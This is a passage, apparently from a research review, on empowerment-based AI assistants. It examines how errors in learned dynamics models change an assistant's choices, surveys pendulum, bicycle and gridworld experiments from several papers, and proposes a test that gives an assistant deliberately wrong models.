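An assistant that takes the highest-scoring action needs only to rank the actions correctly, even if the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose it can open one of two doors for a person. The left door would let the person reach four cells, and the right door would let them reach eight.

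| Scoring model | Left door | Right door | Assistant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 bits | 3 bits | Right |
| 1 bit too high for both doors | 3 bits | 4 bits | Right |
| 2 bits too low for the right door only | 2 bits | 1 bit | Left |

Both wrong models are off by 1 bit on average, but only the second changes the decision. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how an assistant will behave. Similarly, confusing a movable box with a fixed one can reverse the assistant's choice, while an equally large mistake about a room nobody enters may never affect it.

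A uniform error can still do harm if the assistant is able to prolong a run, like the leftover constant in ESR's reward.

It also matters whether the assistant repeats its mistake. If the error comes from random sampling, the next estimate will be different, and the assistant may undo a bad move. If the error comes from a wrong map, it will recur every time, so in the corner example the assistant would keep pushing the eastern block against the hidden wall until it changed its map. An assistant with a learned model, like ESR's, could correct the error, but only if it kept learning after training.

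### Learned dynamics in single-agent experiments

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) came close to directly comparing known and learned dynamics. In its main task, an agent had to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go, and it received no reward for doing so. At each step, the agent considered five possible forces and chose the one that led to the state with the highest three-step empowerment.

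With known dynamics, the agent swung the pendulum upright and kept it there. Jung and colleagues then had the agent learn the dynamics from its own experience. They used *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is, and updated the model every ten steps. The agent reached the upright region after about 250 steps and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps each.

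Jung and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently accurate learned model is as good as knowing the true dynamics, because the pendulum behaved in much the same way with either. They do not compare the learned empowerment scores with the true ones, or test how inaccurate a model can be before the agent fails. They tried two harder tasks, balancing a bicycle and a two-link acrobat, only with known dynamics.

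Their learning agent also raised the scores of actions whose results it could not yet predict, so that it would explore and correct its model. An action with maximum uncertainty received the highest possible score, 6.97 bits for the 125 possible sequences of three actions. An action worth 2 bits received 4.48 bits if its uncertainty was halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

Exploring this way carries little risk with a simulated pendulum that restarts every 500 steps. An assistant that did the same would experiment on someone's surroundings. For example, it might push a block towards a person because it didn't know what would happen.

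The bicycle experiment showed how a small error in the empowerment estimate can change the outcome. The researchers started the bicycle upright but tipping to one side at 20 degrees per second. The agent recovered when it tipped one way but not the other. The dynamics were exact, but the random sampling used to estimate empowerment introduced error. With more samples, the bicycle could recover from both starts. Both were close to the point where a fall becomes unavoidable, so even a small error could cause one.

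*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared approximate empowerment with exact values. The agent received images of small rooms and estimated its empowerment over five steps. A neural network predicted which actions had led from one state to another. The more accurate its predictions, the more information the actions carry about the final state.

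The approximate and exact maps peaked in the same places. In a two-room environment, the correlation between the two sets of values was 1.00, while $R^2$, a measure of fit, was 0.90. If $R^2$ measures how closely the values themselves agree, the estimates seem to have been mostly shifted or rescaled, which would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

The data came from the real environment, so this experiment tested the estimation method, not a learned model of the dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende avoided learning a model because accurate ones are hard to build. They also developed model-based versions of their method, but found them less efficient.

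Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, used a similar estimate but computed it with a dynamics model. The estimate is a lower bound, which in principle prevents overestimates, but with a learned model it only bounds empowerment in the world the model describes. If the model includes a door that doesn't exist, the estimate can be higher than the true empowerment.

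Karl and colleagues gave their agent the true dynamics of a pendulum and had it learn the dynamics in three other tasks. In one of these, it steered a ball towards the centre of a box, where the ball has the most freedom to move. In another, a two-legged robot learned to balance. So learned dynamics can be good enough to produce sensible behaviour. However, the researchers did not compare known and learned dynamics on the same task, so it's unclear how much worse the agent performed because it had to learn them.

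Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, checked learned estimates against a formula based on known dynamics. Their network learns a matrix $G(s)$ that predicts how a sequence of actions $A$ will change what the agent later observes, $O$:

$$O = G(s)\,A + \text{noise}$$

Doubling $G$ adds about 1 bit to the capacity if the agent controls a single quantity and the noise is small, according to the earlier formula for Gaussian noise. A network that doubled $G$ everywhere would therefore leave the ranking of states almost unchanged, but if it doubled $G$ in only one region, the agent would move toward that region.

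Zhao and colleagues compared empowerment maps from five methods. For a ball in a box, all five maps had the right shape. For a pendulum, only their own method and that of Karl and colleagues produced maps resembling the one based on known dynamics, which was itself an approximation covering three time steps. Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the maps before comparing them, which would hide an error in the overall size of the scores.

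In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Karl and colleagues' method produced a map with roughly the right shape, but only Zhao and colleagues' own method consistently kept the pendulum upright. Karl and colleagues had reported reliable swing-ups in their own experiment with known dynamics. Small errors in the map could explain the difference, but so could the way Zhao and colleagues trained the agents.

In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) estimated empowerment with a simplified learned model that predicts a short summary of the final state. In several environments, including very noisy ones, their agent learned roughly as many distinct skills as one using a leading method with access to the true dynamics. This is the most direct comparison between using a simplified learned model and using the true dynamics, but it measured the number of skills, and the agent did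 not use empowerment as a reward for choosing actions.

The method also includes a check that could reveal when the model wrongly treats a locked door as open. A penalty lowers the score if the model treats two action sequences as different but both end in the same state when the agent tries them. Walking into a locked door would then count as the same skill as standing in front of it. An assistant could use this check only after seeing the person try the door.

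### A missing experiment with assistants

A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that deliberately gave an empowerment-based assistant a wrong model of the environment or the human. The closest is still the test with unfamiliar human models in *AssistanceZero*, whose assistant is not based on empowerment.

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) describes a suitable experimental design, though for a different kind of assistance. The researchers alter the AI's inputs by a set amount, have it plan with them, and evaluate the plan in the unaltered model. They repeat this 80 times for each type and size of error and measure how much of the best possible performance remains.

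The same design would work in the block gridworld. Researchers could add false walls or false openings to the scoring model, leave the real grid unchanged, and count how often the human stays trapped. They would need to vary both the number and location of the errors, since one false wall behind the block at a trapped person's only exit could matter more than several across the room.
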